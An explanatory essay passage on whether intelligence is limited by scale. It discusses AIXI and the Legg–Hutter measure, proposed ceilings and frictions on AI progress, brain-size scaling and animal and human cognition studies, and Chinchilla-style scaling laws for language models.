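The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis because of how human brains work. Damage to one part of the visual cortex can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition leaves people able to tell faces apart but unable to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. However, in people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks,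 such as reading Braille, so the same tissue can learn very different functions.

The essay also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average gives patternless problems as much weight as patterned ones. The real world is full of patterns, so we can't infer from the theorems how well a single method could work there.

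Another commenter suggested a mind that uses specialised processes but can create them for almost any task. This fits people better than either a single method or a fixed set of skills, and the essay's author replied that it was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis meant. If such a mind got better at creating processes, it would learn every new subject faster, while a better chess process would only improve its chess. Extra scale could therefore help it learn faster without much improving the skills it already has. Tests of existing skills might miss this gain, though it would count as greater intelligence under Chollet's definition.

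### The best possible agent

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate, has a definite upper limit. Legg and Hutter write it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent π is a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

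The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. The score also eventually levels off as an agent masters more complex environments, because all the environments beyond a certain complexity have very little combined weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify these weights. If most of the problems that matter to us are complicated, the score could level off while an agent was still becoming much more useful.

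Whether the ceiling is finite depends partly on the choice of units. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a machine whose accuracy rises to 100%. When it reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though the change in the machine itself is finite.

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world and starts by giving simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted badly. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining possibilities. It explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity. No other agent does better on the weighted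 average across environments, though some may do better in particular environments.

AIXI learns from evidence in the best possible way, so no agent can improve forever on this measure. Genewein and colleagues, who include both creators of the measure, write that some programs approximate AIXI and are certain to improve with more computing power. This counts against an unavoidable peak. A well-designed agent need not do worse with more resources, since it could leave the extra ones unused. If larger systems do perform worse, the cause must be how people design, train or run them.

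None of this shows where real machines will stop. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the measure in the limit, so the measure is hard to turn into a practical test. Brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for each equal gain in score. The theory also gives no figure for the distance between people and AIXI.

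An environment's weight also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can change K(μ) by up to a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore this change, but a change of 100 bits alters the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Recent work extends the theory to agents that can model themselves this way. Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some support to the idea that present methods could achieve a lot, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

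### Limits that real systems may reach first

Progress could stop well below the theoretical maximum. Ord lists six ceilings. The first is the limit of intelligence itself, because even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, would lose games that nobody can win, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The second is a limit on intelligence per unit of resource, which matters because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and spreading to others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same chip. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially skills hard to put into words. Finally, an AI that improves itself may stall before reaching any of these limits because of weaknesses it had at the start.

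An AI could therefore stop improving while still far from perfect, and two systems could level off at very different levels of ability. A new kind of chip might raise one limit without affecting another.

Ord also separates limits on intelligence from limits on how fast it can grow. If AI systems help design their successors, a round of improvement might take decades for a new chip-making technology, months for a better training run, or seconds for a change to the software around a model. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum and each multiplies capability by the same amount, capability will eventually grow exponentially at a constant rate. This could happen while capability is still far below any ceiling.

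Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. But they describe seven frictions that might slow or stop its progress.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Synthetic data, simulations and learning from interaction |
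| Growing demand for resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency and more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Present methods can't reach human-level generality | Additions to these methods, or new ones |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI systems that do research |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn from human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the physical world |
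| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test superhuman general ability quickly and reliably | AI that writes tests and helps people grade |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

Some of these frictions would stop AI improving over time without making extra scale less useful. If money runs out or governments set limits, capability will level off, but a larger model might still have been better if someone had built it. The abstraction barrier and the limits of neural networks are closer to a true plateau, because they would reduce what a developer gains from more resources.

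Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply the effective supply of computing power by roughly ten each year. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, a company could therefore run 18 times as many of them after little more than a year. The added systems could do more of the thinking, but each experiment would still take as long to run.

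For the abstraction barrier, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but no person of the time could have done so either. It took many generations of people with telescopes and laboratories, and the imagined model has only text. The example shows how much discovery depends on new evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the model would fail because it lacked evidence or because it couldn't form new concepts.

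### Whether experiments cap the value of intelligence

If Pinker is right that experiments take the same time however intelligent the researcher is, intelligence might keep growing after further gains stop being useful. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) uses a simulation to argue that experiments set the pace of discovery. A perfect simulated researcher finishes only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as a superintelligent one.

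Each simulated world contains 100 hypotheses that might be useful and up to 900 duds. The researcher knows some of the useful ones at the start, and can test certain others only after confirming the ones they depend on. At each step it has probability β of picking the most valuable hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. Each test takes 1 unit of time in digital research and 100 in physical research. Luuk treats β as the researcher's intelligence, calling 0.1 regular, 0.9 superintelligent and 1 an oracle. The results below are averages over 100 worlds for each of six scenarios, two of which add compulsory waits for approval.

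| Scenario | Speed-up from β = 0.1 to 0.9 | Speed-up from β = 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no duds | 1.8 times | 1.07 times |
| Most knowledge already available, many duds | 7.5 times | 1.12 times |
| Digital research | 8.6 times | 1.12 times |
| Digital research with approval delays | 2.8 times | 1.02 times |
| Physical research | 8.9 times | 1.09 times |
| Physical research with approval delays | 5.5 times | 1.07 times |

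The small gains in the last column follow almost entirely from the definition of β. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is:

P(β) = β + (1 − β)r

When *r* is 5%, this chance is 90.5% for a β of 0.9 and 100% for a β of 1, so the perfect researcher is about 1.10 times as fast. Even when *r* is close to zero, the advantage can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The simulated averages can be slightly higher because the formula assumes that the mix of hypotheses never changes.

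A researcher who already makes the best choice nine times out of ten has little room to choose better. Researchers lower on the scale have much more to gain. In the simulation, raising β from 0.0009, where choices are almost random, to 0.9 makes physical research 82 times as fast. Nobody knows where human scientists or today's AI systems would fall on this scale, so we can't use the simulation to predict which of these gains a smarter-than-human AI would resemble.

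The scale ends at 1 because the model reduces intelligence to a single number for a single skill, choosing from a list. The model's researcher never thinks of a new hypothesis and learns nothing about one hypothesis from testing another. Real scientists gain a great deal from thinking of new hypotheses and from learning about many hypotheses with one test. For example, if one of a million parts is faulty, checking them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average, but testing half of the remaining parts together each time finds the fault in 20.

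Luuk replies that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, and that the perfect researcher already needs close to the fewest tests possible. This is true in the model, where each discovery requires its own test. But in the faulty-parts example, the saving grows with the number of parts, from about 50-fold for a thousand to about 25,000-fold for a million.

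The model also assumes that intelligence can't make experiments faster. The perfect researcher takes 902 units of time for physical research and 9.4 for digital, so quicker tests would help far more than better choices. Luuk accepts that the simulation leaves out better instruments a superintelligent system might invent, but points out that new instruments need testing too. Most of that testing happens at the beginning, though, while the benefit continues with every later use. All the researchers also make roughly the same number of discoveries in the end, so the model measures only speed and can't show the value of a mind that discovers something others would never have found.

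A more modest claim does hold. If a discovery needs a series of experiments that nobody can shorten, skip or run in parallel, no amount of intelligence will produce it sooner than those experiments allow. Clinical trials take years, and some drug effects take decades to appear. Luuk makes exceptions for mathematics, which needs no physical experiments, and for purely digital work, where tests can be very fast.

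## What brains show about size and intelligence

A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, and an elephant's is about five million times heavier. Comparing animals across this range is an obvious way to investigate whether general intelligence requires a minimum brain size, and whether it peaks or levels off at some size. But these comparisons are hard to interpret, because nobody can enlarge a brain and keep the rest of the animal the same.

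### Why bigger brains are harder to wire

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send electrical pulses along thin fibres called axons. Each axon passes its signal to other cells at junctions called synapses. In a bigger brain many axons have to be longer, so signals arrive later unless they travel faster, and faster axons are thicker. For an axon of length ℓ that carries signals at speed v, the delay is:

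t = ℓ / v

To keep the same delay in a brain twice as wide, signals have to travel twice as fast. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Speed therefore grows with the square root of the width, d. Many axons also have a fatty insulating layer, myelin, which makes signals about ten times as fast at the same width. In these axons, speed grows in proportion to width. The room each axon needs for a constant delay is then:

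- without myelin: d ∝ ℓ², so volume ∝ ℓd² ∝ ℓ⁵
- with myelin: d ∝ ℓ, so volume ∝ ℓd² ∝ ℓ³

Even with myelin, the space needed for long-distance wiring grows faster than the brain's volume. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume, so it has room for eight times as many neurons of the same size. If each neuron keeps its long-distance axon, there are eight times as many of these axons and each takes up eight times as much room, so the wiring needs 64 times the space.

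The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception and planning. It consists of grey matter, which holds the neurons' cell bodies and local connections. The long axons run beneath it in the white matter. In the example above, white matter grows as the square of grey matter, but in real brains it grows more slowly. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, derived a power of about 4/3, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.5. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* later showed that no single power fits all mammals.

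Bigger brains save space by having fewer long connections. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) used brain scans from 14 primate species. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and counted how many pairs of regions were directly connected. The share fell from 52% in the galago, a small nocturnal primate, to between 31% and 37% in the great apes, including humans. The bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain was also smaller relative to the cortex in bigger brains. The galago has one square centimetre of it for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, and humans have one for every 211.

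Large brains also save space by making only a few connections fast. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most of the axons that join the two halves of the brain are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, and only a few are much thicker. The thick axons carry signals faster, but most signals travel through the thin ones and take longer.

Thinner axons would save even more room, but they soon become unreliable. An axon produces an electrical pulse when tiny valves in its surface, called ion channels, open, and heat alone can open one. A thick axon has so many channels that one false opening makes no difference. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred. *The Limits of Intelligence* describes these calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who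 concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit.

### How large a brain could usefully get

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), tried to calculate the best compromise. In their model, a signal has to be able to reach any of the brain's M synapses. If I is the number of connections per unit, then:

steps needed = log M / log I

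number of connections = I × M / 2

With more connections per unit, signals need fewer steps, and each step avoided saves about 2 milliseconds at a synapse. But the extra connections make the brain bigger, so signals have further to travel. The table gives figures for three designs with 10¹⁵ synapses and a signal speed of 10 metres per second.

| Connections per unit | Steps | Width of brain | Time at synapses | Travel time |
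|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (like a human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Every unit to every other | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human-like design is by far the fastest overall. When signal speed also varied, performance peaked at about twice the volume of the human brain, and the human brain performed 20–30% below that peak. The optimum is broad, so a brain somewhat larger or smaller than the best size loses little performance.

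These figures depend on an odd definition of intelligence. Cochrane and colleagues count how many memories a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time, and ignore how cleverly it does so. A brain that searches all its memories indiscriminately therefore scores higher than a slower one that searches only the relevant ones.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reached a similar figure by another route. White matter makes up about 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets, which are tiny monkeys, and about 35% in humans. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman relates the volumes of grey matter (G) and white matter (W) to the volume of the whole brain (V):

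G ∝ V^0.985 and W ∝ V^1.241

In larger brains, grey matter takes up nearly the same share of the volume, but white matter takes up more. The remaining volume, V − G − W, holds everything outside the cortex, including the brain stem and the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. In the model, this remainder grows until the brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain, then shrinks to nothing at about 8,750. Hofman argues that processing capacity peaks at 3,500 cubic centimetres because he expects larger brains to be worse at integrating information.

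This peak is in the volume of the parts of the brain outside the cortex, and inferring a peak in intelligence from it is a guess. The cortex would keep growing, and the model doesn't measure what a brain can do. Hofman also assumes that evolution would keep the same design in a brain more than twice the size of the largest primate brain measured so far.

The predicted size also depends heavily on the exponents. The remainder stops growing when each extra cubic centimetre of brain requires a whole extra cubic centimetre of cortex. Hofman gives human proportions of roughly 50% grey matter and 35% white, and his exponents imply that white matter grows as about the 1.26 power of grey matter. These values put the turning point at about twice human size. Ardesch and colleagues measured a power of 1.10, with a 95% range from 0.99 to 1.21. With a power of 1.10, the same calculation puts the turning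 point at more than 60 times human size. At 1.21 it comes at about three times human size, and at 0.99 it never comes. The two groups did not measure exactly the same parts of the brain, so these figures are rough, but they show that 3,500 is not a firm number.

Hofman also describes a calculation based on the folds of the cortex. Axons leave each fold through an opening at its base, and the total area of these openings is greatest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. All three calculations give a limit of two or three times human size, but they all assume the brain's present design, and evolution has changed that design before. As rodents evolved larger brains, their neurons grew too, while primate neurons stayed small. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains* reports that the volume of the cortex grows as the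 1.65 power of its number of neurons in rodents, but as the 0.97 power in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore take about 45 times as much cortex in a rodent and about nine times as much in a primate. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A limit on useful brain size calculated from rodents alone would therefore have been wrong for primates.

Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit and expects only diminishing returns. That fits the flat optimum better than a sharp peak, and it also fits how much energy brains use. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and in newborns it uses 65%. Evolution would have stopped enlarging our brains once extra neurons were no longer worth the energy they used, even if they would still have made us smarter. In that case, the size of the human brain is a fixed-budget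 optimum, and a species with more food might have done better with a larger one.

None of this sets a limit for machines. A signal takes ten seconds to cross Cochrane's hundred-metre brain, but light in an optical fibre covers the same distance in about half a microsecond. The size of a birth canal and the amount of food an animal can gather don't constrain a data centre. Engineers can also discard a design and start again, while evolution has to adapt existing parts. Size may still involve a trade-off for computers, because chips working on the same problem must exchange data, which takes time and energy. But the details of that trade-off depend on chips and cables, so they can't be inferred from measurements of axons.

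### Brain size or number of neurons

Brain size alone is a poor guide to which animals are clever. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times as big as a mouse's, yet cows don't seem any smarter. A larger body gives the brain more skin to sense and more muscle to control, so biologists tried correcting for body size. Among mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass. The encephalization quotient is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass this rule predicts. It is 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen. *Aging: What We Can Learn From Elephants* gives about 2 for elephants.

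This puts humans first, but it is hard to see why the ratio itself should matter, since losing weight raises it without making anyone more intelligent. Neurons do the processing, so counting them seems more sensible, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has three times as many as a person. However, 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which may be related to controlling the trunk. The human figures in the table come from *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

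| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size (human = 1) | 1 | about 3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only about a third as many neurons. In 2005, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed several possible predictors of animal intelligence and concluded that the best was the number of neurons in the cortex combined with the speed of their signals. Signals also take longer to travel between neurons in elephants and whales, because the neurons are further apart.

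Whales make even this measure doubtful. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the layered part that makes up most of the cortex in mammals, which is more than twice the human number. Perhaps the whale's slower signals offset its larger number of neurons, or perhaps pilot whales are more intelligent than our tests can reveal, since they have no hands and live in the sea. There is also a risk of choosing a measure because it gives the expected answer. Biologists have tried brain mass, relative brain mass, total neurons and cortical neurons, and each new measure appealed partly because it ranked humans first. If a measure was chosen for that reason, the fact that it ranks humans first is not evidence that it explains their intelligence.

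### Tests of problem-solving across species

Experiments that give many species the same task avoid some of this circularity. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014), the largest of these, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it, and failed if it went back to the old place. In the other, an animal learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and animals that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the wall.

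Absolute brain volume predicted success best, considerably better than brain volume adjusted for body size. But The Gist's *Impulsive Animals* (2014) points out that most of the species were primates and that the Asian elephant did not fit the pattern. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, stresses how much the result depends on the primates. Brain size and score were clearly linked among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, so 0.71 is no evidence of a link among the other mammals.

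The lack of a link between brain size and performance on this test is weak evidence that size doesn't matter in the other mammals. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the moved-food task, and a test that is too hard for nearly every species in a group can't show which of them is cleverer.

Birds are a bigger challenge to the idea that intelligence depends on brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that three members of the crow family matched great apes at stopping themselves from making a useless reach. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained bird species still did better than smaller-brained ones, even though the birds as a group equalled primates with far bigger brains. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* offers an explanation. Crows' neurons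 are packed so tightly that the part of their brain corresponding to the cortex has about as many as the cortex of some much larger-brained primates.

The tasks are rather narrow. To avoid bumping into a plastic tube, an animal only has to stop a movement, whereas most people would say self-control means giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later, which requires some thought about the future. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's study but denies that the results show how self-control evolved.

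Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) tested something closer to ordinary problem-solving. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species half an hour to open a metal box of food by sliding its bolt. Scientific American's *Animals with big brains are better at problem solving* reports that 49 animals (35%), from 23 species, succeeded. This time brain size relative to body size predicted success, although species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain size in passerines* describes experiments that linked songbirds' problem-solving to both relative and absolute brain size.

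Comparisons among dog breeds involve fewer differences in brain design because all breeds belong to one species. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which larger-brained breeds were better at holding back an action. The review still calls the link between brain size and ability highly controversial.

These experiments make it likely that a larger brain helps among fairly similar animals. They are much weaker evidence about distantly related groups, whose neurons differ in size and arrangement. None showed related species doing worse above a certain brain size. They could hardly have shown this above human size, because the only larger brains belong to elephants, whales and dolphins, whose brains differ from ours in far more than size.

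### Whether other animals have general intelligence

A puzzle box measures general intelligence, and not just skill with puzzle boxes, only if animals that do well on it also tend to do well on other tasks. In people, g summarises this pattern.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the search for a similar general factor in other species. It found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with one, but warned that a statistical factor needs further checks before anyone calls it intelligence, particularly in primates. A bold mouse may do better than a nervous one on every test because it explores the apparatus more, and a healthy or hungry animal may also do better across the board. Any of these differences would produce a general factor even if the animals had no general reasoning ability.

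A general factor among mice means that a mouse that does well at one task tends to do well at others. It doesn't establish that the same holds across species, which is the pattern relevant to comparing their brain sizes. The songbird experiments give a small hint that it does. Species that often invent new ways of getting food in the wild solved more problems in captivity, but species that often try new foods did not. Ability at novel problems therefore carried over from one setting to another, and willingness to try something new did not explain it.

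### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another removes most differences in brain design. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of brain volume and intelligence, covering more than 8,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.24, where 0 would mean that brain volume doesn't predict scores at all and 1 that it predicts them perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with brain volume, about 6%. They also found signs that researchers had published strong results more readily than weak ones, which would make the published average too high.

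Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by announcing their method before analysing brain scans of 13,608 British adults. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and fluid intelligence, which corresponds to under 4% of the variation. They had already allowed for sex, age, height, social and economic position, and ancestry, which could all distort the result. For example, men have bigger brains on average, and a well-fed childhood might make someone both taller and better at tests.

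The link therefore seems real but small. It could have causes that Nave and colleagues didn't measure, so it doesn't prove that extra brain volume makes people cleverer. Someone with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely people differ. With a correlation of 0.19 to 0.24, we should expect their brain to be only 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations larger than average. If a standard deviation of brain volume is about a tenth of the average, their brain would be about 6% or 7% larger.

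The brain's wiring may also matter. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to measure how directly different areas communicate, and found that people with shorter routes between areas tended to have higher IQs. The same year, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that people with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory, which is the ability to hold several things in mind at once. They tested only 29 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But direct connections take up a lot of space and energy, so it makes sense that they would help.

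### Millidge's puzzle

The AI researcher Beren Millidge noticed that these facts fit badly with what we know about neural networks. Under the power laws for AI models, a small increase in size barely reduces error. Brains vary little in size from person to person, so people should all be about equally clever. Yet a few people make most of the advances in science, while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

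Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.076 for language models. At that rate, making a network 7% larger would remove about half a percent of its reducible error, and doubling it would remove only about 5%. It is hard to believe that a half-percent difference in error separates an ordinary person from one with an IQ of 145.

Brains might vary more than Millidge claims. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the number of neurons in the cortex varied between people by 100% or more, and in one of them it ranged from 10 to 25 billion. Neurons are difficult to count, and even the averages differ between the three studies, so some of this variation may be error. But even if all of it is real, and one person can have about twice as many neurons as another, that corresponds to a difference of only 5% on the language-model curve, which is too small to resolve the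 puzzle.

Millidge considers four explanations. The first is that a tiny drop in error might bring a great many new tasks within reach, which could happen with tasks that take many steps. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step argument about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy at each step, they would complete it about 90% of the time.

Millidge goes further and suggests that the number of solvable tasks might rise fast enough to cancel the diminishing returns, so that doubling a network's size would double the number of tasks it can solve. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and it depends on which tasks we count. Small reductions in error can matter a great deal even if the two effects don't cancel exactly.

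The second explanation is that people are more alike than they look. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend from behind or follow the plot of a film. IQ tests leave out tasks that everyone can do, and tasks that no one can do, because they don't separate people. The tests therefore cover a narrow range of difficulty and make the differences within it look larger. Millidge accepts part of this but thinks it can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between being able to invent new technology and not being able to is large by any standard. That is fair, although inventions also depend on education, colleagues and luck.

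A third possibility is that differences in intelligence between people come mainly from things other than brain size. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and Millidge suggests that these make signals in the brain noisier. Noise would harm a long chain of reasoning, where errors accumulate, more than recognising an object at a glance. It could also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because a brain with less noise can reliably identify what is in view sooner. Many mutations with small effects would also produce a bell curve of test scores.

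If this is right, even the cleverest people fall short of what a human-sized brain could do with no harmful mutations. Forecasts that compare AI models with brains by size would then underestimate what a network of that size can achieve. Removing the mutations would bring diminishing gains, and a person with none left would need a bigger brain to improve further.

The last explanation is that some people's brains have a better design, so they gain more from the same number of neurons. Millidge considers this unlikely, partly because differences in design ought to show up in brain scans and he knew of no such findings. But van den Heuvel's scans, which showed shorter routes in people with higher IQs, are roughly this kind of finding. Millidge also expects designs to differ in distinct jumps, which would not produce a bell curve. He admits, though, that fine details of wiring could vary gradually.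 In that case, this explanation would be hard to distinguish from the one about mutations, which might do their damage by disturbing the wiring.

Millidge favours a mixture of the first and third explanations, with a little of the second. The correlations with brain volume support the third or the fourth. If size is associated with only about 5% of the variation in scores, the other 95% must come from something else, and a scaling law for size doesn't measure those other effects. The curves for AI models show how performance changes when researchers vary a network's size but keep the training method the same. Two networks of equal size can perform very differently, without contradicting the curves, if one has better data or a better design.

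Millidge may also dismiss experience too quickly. He thinks people take in similar amounts of data and that genes cannot affect the amount. But a curious child asks more questions and reads more books, and genes may well influence curiosity. Over twenty years, small differences in what people choose to pay attention to could lead to large differences in what they learn.

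## Experiments that vary model size and thinking time

Researchers can change the size of a neural network without changing much else, which they can't do with a brain. They can train dozens of networks of different sizes on the same text, or let a trained model think for longer before it answers. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether intelligence requires a minimum scale, peaks at a certain scale or levels off, although most of them use models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

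### Why each training budget has a best size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger network and more text. They trained over 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and summarised the results in a formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because what people write is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, E, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the experiments.

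Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total compute C is about 6ND. If C can't change, a network twice as big can read only half as much. Replacing D with C/6N gives:

L = E + A / N^α + B (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the penalty for size shrinks and the penalty for reading too little rises. The loss is lowest where a slightly bigger network would gain exactly as much from its size as it lost from reading less:

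best N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

Since α and β are nearly equal, the best network size grows roughly as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best network is about ten times as big and is trained on about ten times as much text.

The table calculates this using constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which corrected the original estimates: E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The smaller budget is 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the amount DeepMind used to train a model called Gopher. The table shows reducible loss (L minus E), so lower is better.

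| Parameters | Gopher's budget | 100 times Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.214 | 0.188 |
| 70 billion | 0.157 | 0.096 |
| 700 billion | 0.212 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 0.425 | 0.092 |

For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives a best size of about 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. A network ten times bigger or smaller, trained with the same compute, has about 35% more reducible loss. With a hundred times as much compute, the best size rises to about 770 billion parameters, so the best network in the table is the 700-billion-parameter one, which was far too big for Gopher's budget.

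Loss is therefore lowest at 70 billion parameters only because Gopher's computing budget is fixed. If a developer keeps the text at 1.4 trillion tokens and uses as much computing as each network needs, the reducible loss falls from 0.157 at 70 billion parameters to 0.112 at 700 billion and 0.092 at 7 trillion. Training the two larger networks takes 10 and 100 times as much computing, respectively, as training the 70-billion-parameter network.

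Like the simpler power laws, this formula cannot produce a true peak, so the evidence against a peak in next-word prediction comes from how well such formulas fit real training runs.

### How the estimates changed

Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the network bigger. With ten times the compute, they would have made it 5.5 times as big and given it only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each batch of text. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same timetable in every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

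Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. It scored 67.5% on a collection of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

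The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla and the paper's two other methods of estimation. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that each of three ways of counting still led to about 20.

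The rule is much less certain for models far bigger than the ones in the experiments. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the two separate penalties allow. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power k:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

This version's error in predicting new training runs was between a third and two-thirds of the original formula's. At the scale of the leading models, the two formulas' estimates of the best ratio of text to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

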